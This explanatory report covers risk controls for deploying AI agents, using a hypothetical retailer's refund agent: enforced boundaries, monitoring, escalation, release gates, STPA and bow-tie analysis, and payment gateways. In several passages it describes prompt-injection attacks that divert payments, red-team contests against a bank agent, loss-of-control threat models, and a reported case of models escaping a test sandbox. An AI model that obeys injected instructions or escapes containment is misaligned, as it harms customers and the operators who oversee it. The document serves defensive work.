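# Risk management frameworks for AI deployment: boundaries, monitoring, escalation and release gates

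## What a deployment control framework is and what it is made of

A deployment control framework is the set of measures that an organisation puts around an AI system that makes decisions or acts on the organisation's behalf. Banks have long used such measures for the statistical models that score loan applicants. Retailers, software firms and public bodies now need them for AI agents, which answer customers, change records and move money. Frameworks use different terms, but most have the same four components: a boundary on what the system can reach, monitoring of what it does, an escalation path that refers problems to someone who can stop them, and a governance gate that the system must pass before release or wider use. Each of these is a control, meaning any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a line of code or a duty rota.

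### Scoring models and agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines AI systems to include any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This covers both a film recommender and a system that refuses mortgages. Deployment controls matter most for a narrower class, AI decision systems, whose output decides something or triggers an action. These include scoring models and agents, which fail in different ways.

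A scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about a person or a transaction and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued in April 2026, similarly defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Other software or a clerk then compares the number with a threshold and approves or refuses the loan. Harm therefore tends to come from an error repeated across thousands of unremarkable cases. It may take months to show, because a bank learns that its scores were too generous only when the loans go bad. Applicants wrongly refused a loan may never appear in the figures.

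An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Each request it makes to a tool, such as to run a command or issue a payment, is a tool call. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports no consensus on an exact definition of an agent, but it distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Its autonomy is the extent to which it decides for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how often a person steps in. An agent that is free to search every file for the cause of a fault but cannot change any of them has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space.

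A single tool call by an agent can cause harm. Early mistakes can also carry into later steps. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock. Agents also read text written by strangers, so an instruction hidden in a web page can redirect them, an attack called prompt injection. Somebody has to build an agent's boundary, whereas a scoring model's design supplies much of its boundary because the model can only return a number.

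### A refund agent

A hypothetical retailer's AI agent handles 20,000 refund requests a day, averaging €40 each. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy and, if the claim passes, calls the payment software. About 1 in 2,000 of its actions is harmful, such as paying someone who has no valid claim or sending the money to the wrong account. Nothing distinguishes these actions from the others before the agent takes them.

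The figures are made up, but problems like this are common. Staff cannot read every case at that volume, and the error rate is low enough that a manager who samples a few dozen cases will probably find nothing wrong.

### What each component does

The boundary is the enforced limit on what a system can reach, read, change or spend. For the refund agent, it might be a payment tool that rejects any sum above the price of the order, together with database permissions that let the agent read orders and nothing else. A boundary prevents the harms its designers foresaw and limits the size of some they did not foresee. IMDA advises organisations to enforce limits on tool use by blocking the tool in software rather than telling the agent in its written instructions not to use it, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

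Monitoring covers the behaviour that the boundary permits. A monitor can be a fixed rule, a statistical test or another AI model. It only detects harm and raises an alert, so the harm continues unless a person or other software acts on that alert.

The escalation path is the predefined route by which an alert or a doubtful case reaches someone with authority to act. It limits harm by shortening the time to containment, which runs from the start of harmful behaviour until that behaviour can do no more damage. A doubtful case can also be escalated before the agent acts, for example when a payment is held until a person approves it.

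A governance gate is a point at which someone decides, based on stated evidence, whether a system may be released, changed or used more widely. It applies to the whole system rather than single actions, and it prevents harm by keeping the system away from customers until someone has shown that its controls work.

A single case of refund fraud can involve every part of the framework. A customer returns a €45 pair of shoes at a shop, gets the money back at the till, and then asks the agent for the same refund online. The payment tool checks the request against the price of the order and earlier online refunds, but it has no data from the tills. The request therefore passes the boundary, and the retailer refunds the €45 a second time. The customer does the same with other orders, and has the money sent to the same account each time. At the fifth payment, a monitoring rule that counts refunds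 per account alerts the payments manager on duty, who has the authority to suspend the agent's access to the payment tool and does so. The retailer has lost five refunds, but the suspension prevents a sixth. Before the agent gets its access back, it must pass a gate that requires a test showing that the payment tool, now connected to the till records, rejects a refund that a shop has already paid.

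The boundary still limited each loss to the price of the goods. The monitor caught the fraud because it counted payments per bank account. If it had instead searched for duplicate refunds in the ledger that the payment tool uses, the missing till data would have caused it to fail too. Engineers call a single fault that disables several controls at once a common-cause failure. The agent had also passed an earlier gate, at launch, without anyone asking which refunds the ledger left out.

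### Where the components come from

Banks worked out much of this for scoring models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had guidance on credit scoring models as early as 1997, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, widely known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Even a sound model can carry high model risk if people use it for the wrong purpose.

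The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the core of the old guidance: validation, generally before a model's first use, then continued monitoring, and "effective challenge". Effective challenge means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. The new guidance also lets a bank use a model before validation when business need is urgent, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime, in effect allowing a tighter boundary or better monitoring in place of a release gate.

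A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to rely on their general risk management. The guidance is also not binding, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that failure to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. The OCC has separately published a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. That framework includes agents and covers human control, performance monitoring, testing and risk tiers.

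Safety engineering, which developed around chemical plants, aircraft and reactors, contributed the practices of listing hazards before operation starts and placing several barriers, as independent of one another as possible, between a hazard and the people it could hurt. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the US framework, uses some of the same vocabulary. It calls for systems that "fail safely" and whose residual risk, the risk left over once the controls are in place, stays within the organisation's tolerance.

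Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, comes from information security. So does the assumption that some attacks will succeed, which is why security teams plan for detection and recovery as well as prevention. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework reflects this in its six functions, which *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

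In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA extended that approach to agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices, chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its central term is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. Traditional security focuses on intruders, but a control incident starts with the operator's own system. The shoe fraud would probably not count as one, since a dishonest customer asked for the refunds. The retailer needs controls against both fraud of that kind and control incidents.

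### Three general frameworks

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use in any sector. It has four functions. Govern sets policies and responsibilities, Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage uses the results to respond to risk. NIST leaves nearly every quantity open. An organisation must document how much risk it tolerates, but NIST does not specify how much is tolerable, how many harmful actions a monitor may miss or how soon someone must answer an alert. NIST also states that the actions are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence. The security blog RockCyber nonetheless recommends the Govern function because it "reads like a checklist", and many busy organisations will probably use it that way. According to the framework's overview page, NIST released a supplement on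 generative AI in July 2024 and is revising the 2023 text.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and RockCyber suggests adding it on top of NIST's framework for that reason. But the certificate covers the management system and does not establish that, for example, the payment limit on a particular agent holds. The organisation also selects its own controls, based on its own risk assessment.

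Singapore's framework is the only one of the three written for agents. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. It is much closer to engineering than NIST's text, as a comparison by component shows.

| Component | NIST | IMDA |
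|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Specify the scope of use; document internal controls for each part of the system | Least-privilege access to tools and data; fixed procedures for routine tasks; isolated environments for high-risk work such as running code |
| Monitoring | Monitor the system in production; document the risks that nobody can measure | Log the agent's steps; set alert thresholds; decide on an intervention for each type of alert |
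| Escalation path | Clear lines of communication; response times among the safety metrics | Human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions; refusal by default when no approver is reachable |
| Governance gate | An initial go/no-go decision after mapping; evidence that residual risk is within tolerance | Tests before deployment; gradual rollout; fresh review after material changes |

Even so, the retailer could follow Singapore's framework closely and still not know what to build. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval. Taken literally, this could require a person to approve every refund the agent pays, yet the framework also warns that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. Elsewhere it sensibly suggests requiring approval only for payments above a predefined amount, but the retailer must decide whether that amount should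 be €50 or €500, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

Escalation is probably the least settled part. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the remaining work, which includes updating the agency's incident-response guidelines and clarifying which duties fall to a model's developer, its deployer and its users. A retailer that rents its agent from a vendor has to divide these duties with the vendor by contract. Legal duties, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, also apply, and AI laboratories have their own release frameworks.

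### Controls on paper and controls that run

Many of the requirements in these frameworks are for documents such as policies, system inventories and role descriptions. An organisation needs these documents, but they don't enforce themselves. Suppose the retailer's policy requires a person to approve every refund above €200. If the payment software accepts a €900 refund from the agent without that approval, the retailer has no control enforcing its policy. A control that worked at launch can also fail later, for example if its alerts still go to a manager who has left.

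Standard-setters call for checks that controls are in place and working. The Federal Reserve expects internal audit to evaluate whether a bank has implemented its model policies, and NIST calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective. IMDA advises teams deploying OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with permissive default settings, to attempt forbidden actions before release and check whether the restrictions block them.

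City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test its internal agent system in a similar way. Knovel logged in with accounts restricted to one area of the business and asked indirect questions about other areas. For example, it asked about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue from an account cleared only for property. It then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. This could reveal leaks that a list of access rights would miss, since the list shows only who is supposed to see the data.

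## Listing what could go wrong and deciding how much freedom to allow

Planning starts with an inventory, because an organisation can only test the controls on systems it knows it has. The planners then state the losses they want to avoid, identify how each system could cause them, rate those risks, and decide how much the system may do without human involvement.

### Inventory and losses

The inventory should include internal tests and suppliers' systems. At the retailer, a developer's test copy of the refund agent might still have a working key to the payment software. The supplier of the returns website might have switched on its own agent in a routine update. Neither system was formally launched, so a list of launched products would probably miss both. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, which also makes it easier to find and remove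 agents that are no longer needed. Each entry should list at least the system's owner, its purpose, the data and tools it can access, and someone who can switch it off.

Suppliers' agents are harder to describe because the buyer sees less of how they work. By default, the drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines agents that come with purchased software to that software's platform. The vendor has presumably tested its agent there, but may not have tested actions in other companies' systems.

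The next step is to list losses. The *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 safety engineering manual, defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. It suggests asking what each of them values and turning each value into a loss. The retailer's list might include money paid on false claims, refunds that honest customers never receive, and exposure of customers' purchases. "Agent error" does not belong on the list because it is a cause of losses.

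If developers write this list alone, they will probably put the company's losses first. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build agents. The developers prioritized risks that threatened performance, user adoption or client needs, and paid less attention to privacy and job displacement. The pattern may differ at other companies, but it is a good reason to have customer service staff help write the retailer's list.

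Planners then look for the ways a system could cause these losses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mention workshops and expert forecasting for this, but no systematic method. Older industries have several systematic methods, and two of them suit the refund agent.

### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram maps the causes and consequences of one unwanted event. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2022), a guide from the UN's aviation agency, calls that event the top event. Lines run from the causes on the left, through the event in the middle, to the consequences on the right. Preventive controls sit on the left-hand lines, and controls that limit the consequences sit on the right-hand ones.

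The retailer's team writes "the agent pays a refund that the retailer does not owe" in the middle. On the left it lists possible causes and what should block each one. For example, a shop may have already refunded the item, which a check against the till records should catch, or a customer's message may contain hidden instructions, which a filter on incoming messages should catch. On the right it lists what could happen next. A dishonest customer may repeat the trick, which the alert on refunds per account should limit. The money may also have gone to the account of a stranger, who may withdraw it before anyone asks the bank to return it.

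The team has nothing to put on that last line because the retailer has no procedure for recalling a payment. A bow-tie helps expose such gaps because the team has to follow each consequence to its end.

The last step is to look for conditions that weaken a control, which ICAO calls escalation factors. For example, if the till records go offline every Sunday night for maintenance, the check against them stops working then.

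A bow-tie diagram full of controls can be falsely reassuring. Lee and colleagues had each developer draw one for a risk their own team had tried to reduce. The developers could name plenty of controls but had no reliable way to assess whether the controls worked. ICAO also warns that the method deals with one event at a time, assumes a simple chain of causes, and can oversimplify highly automated systems.

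Researchers disagree about using bow-tie analysis for the gravest AI risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches a bow-tie whose central event is people losing control of a powerful agent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set the method aside because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. Their objection matters less for refunds, where each wrong payment is a distinct event.

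### STPA

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a command can be unsafe even when every component works properly, because the circumstances may be wrong for it.

The analysis has four steps. The first is to state the losses and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard for the retailer is "a valid claim stays unpaid past the promised date". The *STPA Handbook* advises listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", because the hazards should specify what unsafe means. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that valid claims must be paid by the promised date.

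The second step is to draw a diagram showing who commands what and what information comes back. At the retailer, the payments manager can suspend the agent's access to the payment software, and the agent can use that software to make payments. The manager receives alerts and payment records. The third step is to examine how each command could be unsafe.

| Command | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Applied too long |
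|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: pay a refund | An honest customer gets nothing | Someone with no valid claim gets the money | The refund goes out before the shoes come back | Not applicable, since a payment is a single act |
| Manager: suspend payments | A fraud continues | Honest customers wait although nothing is wrong | The fraudster has already collected | Honest customers still wait after the fault is fixed |

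In the fourth step, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about. A suspension might last too long, even if the software works as designed, because the manager's screen shows fraud alerts but not the number of customers waiting. The manager goes home, and the next one on duty assumes that someone is still investigating.

This hazard is easy to miss in a bow-tie diagram, because the diagram for wrong payments shows suspension on the right, as a control that limits harm. The harm suspension causes would need a second diagram. That harm could be the larger problem. The shoe fraud cost the retailer €225, while each day of suspension would delay almost €800,000 in valid refunds.

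STPA could easily miss the payment recall, because the retailer has no recall procedure and so the drawing contains no recall command to examine. A careful analyst might still notice the gap, because the *STPA Handbook* also calls for constraints on what must happen once a hazard has occurred. A team that has time should use both methods.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to an agent doing research inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. He also cites a Google pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

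Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to examine a coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they found was a stop command that arrives too late because the organisation's decision procedure is slow, even though someone has correctly seen the need for it. One of the related methods showed that the published frameworks name someone who can widen a deployment but nobody who can narrow it. The team lacked the operating data to confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they expect other analysts to produce a different list.

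*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives enforceable rules from the losses they are meant to prevent. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. The loss is the user's privacy, and the resulting rule is that no email may contain data private from its recipient. The researchers then built a formal model of the system and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search found leaks only when the rules were absent. However, the researchers checked only the model and had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent.

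These studies show that STPA produces plausible and specific hazards for AI systems. None of them measured whether incidents fell afterwards.

Analysts have also begun to use language models for parts of the work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft possible causes and warn that doing so can skew which causes people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool and derives 29 principles for governing it. The retailer should include any such tool in its inventory.

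### Rating what the analysis finds

STPA is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) notes, so it produces hazards without saying how likely they are. The retailer still has to decide which to deal with first and how tightly to control each action. Five properties matter most:

- **Severity** is how much harm one wrong action can do. A wrong refund costs about €40.
- **Reversibility** is whether anyone can undo it. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can reschedule, with an email to an outsider.
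- **Speed** is how fast harm builds up compared with how fast someone could notice. The refund agent handles about 14 requests a minute.
- **Scale** is how many people or payments the same fault can reach.
- **Autonomy** makes behaviour less predictable, so IMDA treats it as a factor in likelihood.

A mortgage-scoring model has almost no autonomy and its mistakes emerge slowly, but a family that loses a house because of a wrong refusal can't get it back. A refund agent's individual mistakes are trivial by comparison, but they can multiply within an hour. A single risk score would hide these differences, which affect the kind of control each system needs.

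### What a risk matrix hides

Many organisations nevertheless use a single score from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In an example from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), both scales run from 1 to 5, and the score is their product. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 90%. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience, and a severity of 5 is a death or a loss above $10 million.

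Two careful managers could give the refund agent different likelihood scores under this scheme, depending on whether they considered a single refund or a day's work. The chance that any one action is harmful is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, which gives likelihood 1, but the chance of at least one harmful action in a day is over 99.99%, which gives likelihood 5. Multiplying the scores is also crude, because a near-certain inconvenience and a death with a probability just under 1% both score 5.

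*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such problems are built into the method. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When frequent harms tend to be mild and severe ones rare, its rankings can be worse than random.

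A risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high, and suppose the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 has one high rating, so the matrix makes it a medium risk. A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 has none, so it counts as low. But multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.065 for the "medium" risk and 0.14 for the "low" one, so the "low" risk is more than twice as large.

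Risk matrices look less flawed when tested on real data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, rated 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry, of which the common ones were mostly mild. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did separate low risks from medium ones. It put risks in the wrong order only after the researchers generated extra data points. They recommend letting a matrix inform decisions but not drive them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

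The main argument for the matrix is speed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes it as a useful way to see quickly which issues matter most, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends it to AI developers despite listing several of its flaws. Speed is a reasonable argument for using a matrix to decide which of 60 hazards to study this month, but a poor reason to let the score decide how much an agent may do, especially when the organisation has figures it could multiply directly.

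### Expected loss and the rare disaster

The retailer's refund agent takes 20,000 actions a day. If 1 in 2,000 is harmful, that makes 10 harmful actions a day. At an average cost of €40 each, the expected loss is €400 a day, or €146,000 a year. The retailer can compare that with the cost of a better check, and may reasonably decide to accept some of the loss.

Now suppose that fraudsters discover wording that makes the agent approve any claim. They use it on thousands of orders overnight and take €2 million, none of which the retailer recovers. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 on any given day, it adds €200 to the expected daily loss, so by that measure it is half as important as the routine errors.

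That comparison is misleading because the retailer pays the €400 in small amounts every day but would lose the €2 million all at once. The chance of that within five years is about 17%. A large chain might absorb the loss, but a small one could go bankrupt and miss the good years that make the average look tolerable.

The estimate is also weak. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from this fraud is €2,000 a day, five times the routine figure, and the agent could run for years before anyone could tell from its records which number was right. Similarly, Carlucci and colleagues declined to rate their hazards because, without operating data, the ratings would have seemed more precise than they were.

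A rare, irreversible loss therefore needs its own limit, which applies however unlikely the loss is. The retailer pays out about €33,000 in an average hour. If the payment software caps total payments at €100,000 in any hour, and someone stops the agent within two hours, the retailer can lose at most about €200,000 to the fraud.

### Setting the permitted freedom

Autonomy is the only one of the five properties that the organisation can choose freely, so it comes last. The software company Dayos, another of IMDA's case studies, set autonomy this way for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve.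 It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The case shows that the scheme is workable, and Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rates that would help show whether the scheme is safe.

Dayos rated types of action instead of giving the whole agent one rating, and the retailer should do the same. An agent that can safely answer questions about deliveries may still be unfit to change a payment limit. The worst of an action's ratings should decide its tier, since an average would let a small sum offset the fact that nobody can get it back. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose that agents earn more autonomy in stages by demonstrating reliability, though they have not tested the scheme. The retailer could start with these tiers:

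| Risk tier | Refund agent's actions | Permitted freedom | Required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor and easy to undo | Answering questions about an order | Acts alone | Read-only access; logs; regular audit of a sample |
| 2. Minor singly, but fast and numerous | Refunds up to €200 to the card that paid | Acts alone within limits | Caps per refund and per hour; live monitoring; a manager on duty who can suspend payments; tests before release |
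| 3. Costly or hard to undo | Refunds above €200, or to any other account | Proposes, and a person decides | All tier 2 controls; payment software that refuses to pay without approval |
| 4. Potentially ruinous or irreversible | Changing payment limits; exporting customer records | None | No access to the tools; a new risk assessment and governance gate before any change |

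## Limiting what the system can reach and do

The retailer has decided that its agent may pay refunds of up to €200 on its own and may not change payment limits at all. If the retailer only writes these rules into the agent's instructions, the agent will usually follow them, but nothing will stop it when it doesn't.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction such as "do not delete customer records" reaches the model as text, alongside the customer's message and everything else the agent has read during the task, so a cleverly worded message can override it. An enforced limit works outside the model. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete records, the database rejects any delete command, regardless of why the agent sent it.

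*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested whether checking each transfer against a list of permitted recipients and amounts stops AI agents from making forbidden payments. Uchibeke's company, which makes software that checks agents' payments, offered prizes to people who could talk a simulated bank's agent into paying a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, with and without the check. Where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, money reached a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. With the check, 25,370 permitted payments still went through.

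The models did fairly well on their own, failing about once in 550 runs. But 2 of the 790 contest sessions accounted for half of the failures, so the average is a poor guide to what the next inventive attacker will manage. The figure of zero also depends on a correct list of recipients, and the check's own maker reported it.

In a separate test, Uchibeke instructed the model to call the payment tool and told it that a guard would intercept the call. With the guard removed, the payment went through in 5,362 of 22,320 runs. An organisation could create the same danger if it loosens an agent's instructions because it trusts a control, and that control later fails.

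### Seven layers

The retailer needs several enforced limits, because each leaves gaps.

| Layer | What it contains | What it costs in usefulness | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity and short-lived credentials | Use of stolen or borrowed access | Work stops if the service that issues credentials is down | Agent actions logged under an employee's name; an expired credential that still works |
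| Least privilege | Harm through tools and data the job does not need | Staff must handle unusual requests | The agent opens records unrelated to its task |
| Gateway | Harmful use of a permitted tool | A short delay; some valid calls refused | Payments with no matching gateway record |
| Sandbox | Damage by code the agent runs | Slower work | Files change outside the sandbox |
| Outbound network limits | Data sent out; harmful code brought in | The agent cannot look things up online | Traffic to an unlisted address |
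| Spending and rate limits | The total loss from many small actions | Honest customers wait on busy days | Totals above the cap |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Permanent loss of data | Storage costs; recent changes may be lost | A trial restoration fails |

### Identity and least privilege

The agent should have its own account. If it uses an employee's, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a payment, and the payments manager cannot cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

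In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that identify both the agent and the person it is acting for. Each tool then allows only actions that both the agent and that person are permitted to take. If a customer asks for a stranger's order, the order database rejects the request, even though the agent also serves the stranger.

A copied credential may work indefinitely unless it expires. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that ties each credential to one request, so a thief cannot attach it to a different one. The prototype would still accept an exact copy of the original request, because its credentials never expire and it keeps no record of those already used. The retailer could then pay the same refund twice.

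Least privilege also applies to tool design. A tool that can only refund a named order to the card that paid for it is safer than one that can send any sum to any account, because the agent has fewer choices to get wrong.

Podala Narasimha also writes that serious harm typically requires three properties together: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send information out or change something. Removing any one of them sharply limits what a hidden instruction can do. The refund agent needs all three because it reads strangers' messages, opens their orders and pays them. The retailer can still narrow each one by letting the agent open only one order at a time, reply only to the logged-in customer and pay only the original card.

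Another option is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the customer's message and passes on only an order number and a reason code, and another, which never sees the message, plans the refund. This separation can reduce the number of tasks the system completes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that CaMeL, a design of this kind, completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, some of which contain hidden malicious instructions.

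### Permission levels

Podala Narasimha's scheme for agents that run cloud infrastructure sets how freely an agent can act according to what a tool does and the environment it is used in. Teams usually keep a development environment for building, a staging environment for testing changes before release, and a production environment that serves customers.

| What the tool does | Development | Staging | Production |
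|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft a change or do a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act: change something | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

The "propose" level is the most useful idea here because an agent can do most of the work on a repair by drafting a change for review, without being able to apply it.

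The retailer could not copy the production column unchanged, because every refund changes something in production and would need approval. Its own €200 threshold works better for refunds. Letting an agent read customer records automatically is also too permissive, because it can leak data even if it can't change it.

### One refund through the gateway

A gateway is software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy. If a customer returns a €65 jacket by post and asks for the money back, the gateway would check the agent's call to the refund tool against that policy.

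1. The agent asks the gateway to refund €65 for the order to the original card. The agent holds no key to the payment software.
2. The gateway checks the agent's credential and the customer's login, and confirms that the order belongs to that customer.
3. It confirms that this agent may use the refund tool.
4. It compares the details with the retailer's records. The jacket cost €65, neither the website nor a shop has refunded it, the carrier has scanned the return parcel, and the card matches.
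5. It adds €65 to the running totals for the customer and for the hour, which both stay within their limits.
6. It attaches the payment key, forwards the call and records its decision.
7. The payment software checks the amount and the hourly total again, then pays.

Suppose the customer's message contains a hidden instruction to pay another account, and the agent obeys. The gateway finds the mismatch at step 4 and holds the payment until a person approves it, even if the hidden instruction itself goes undetected. But if the parcel contains an old jumper instead of the jacket, every check passes and the retailer loses €65.

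The delay is small. In Uchibeke's earlier paper, *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a similar check took a median of 53 milliseconds. Wrongly refused calls are the larger problem. When Ali and colleagues tested their policy checks on synthetic requests, the checks refused about 4% of the valid ones. At that rate, the retailer's gateway would block about 800 valid refunds a day to stop at most 10 harmful ones. Refund rules are simpler and may wrongly refuse fewer requests, but the retailer should test them on past refunds before switching them on.

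Ali and colleagues also used AgentDojo to test a gateway with two fixed rules. Any destination in a call, such as a bank account, had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. A high-risk action, such as deletion, needed a matching word in the request. The gateway blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that required an action with side effects, and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The researchers replayed prepared calls instead of running a live model, so the test could not show what an agent would try after a refusal.

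Their prototype for the synthetic requests also used a risk score, and refused anything above 75:

*Risk = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × distrust*

Each component runs from 0 to 100, but a message with the highest possible prompt risk adds only 35 points to the weighted average, so it passes if the other components are low. With this kind of scoring, it is unsurprising that prompt injection still partly succeeded in every version the researchers tested. The retailer should let a single severe warning stop a payment, just as it lets an action's worst rating decide its tier.

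Fixed rules have gaps too. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. By the benchmark's measure, it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from more than 44% to zero. But hidden instructions still diverted some payments to payees already known to the bank, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks. The retailer's equivalent would be a refund to the right customer's card for the wrong order.

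A gateway also checks a call before its consequences are known. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested similar controls on simulated robots. The controls intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but checks made before an action could not detect conditions that changed once it was under way. When the researchers added continuous monitoring, the share of runs that continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

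### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox matters most for agents that write and run code. The refund agent does neither, so the retailer should not give it any tool that runs code. A software company's coding agent has to run programs, and a standard container, the usual way to separate programs on one machine, may not isolate them. Containers share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a single flaw in the kernel can let a program escape.

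Podala Narasimha recommends either a substitute kernel that handles the sandboxed program's requests or a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Each session gets a fresh sandbox with no credentials. These barriers can also have flaws. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

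Network limits restrict what an escaped program, or an agent following a hidden instruction, can reach. The safest starting point is to block all outgoing connections and then allow only those the work requires. The list of allowed connections should use domain names rather than IP addresses, because a service's IP address can change.

A shared internal service can undo this isolation. Suppose a sandbox has no internet connection but can use an internal library of software packages, which downloads new packages from the internet. Each connection looks acceptable on its own, since the first stays inside the company and the second is needed to download packages, but together they link the sandbox to the internet. A flaw in the library or an overly permissive setting could let a program in the sandbox use that link for something other than downloading packages.

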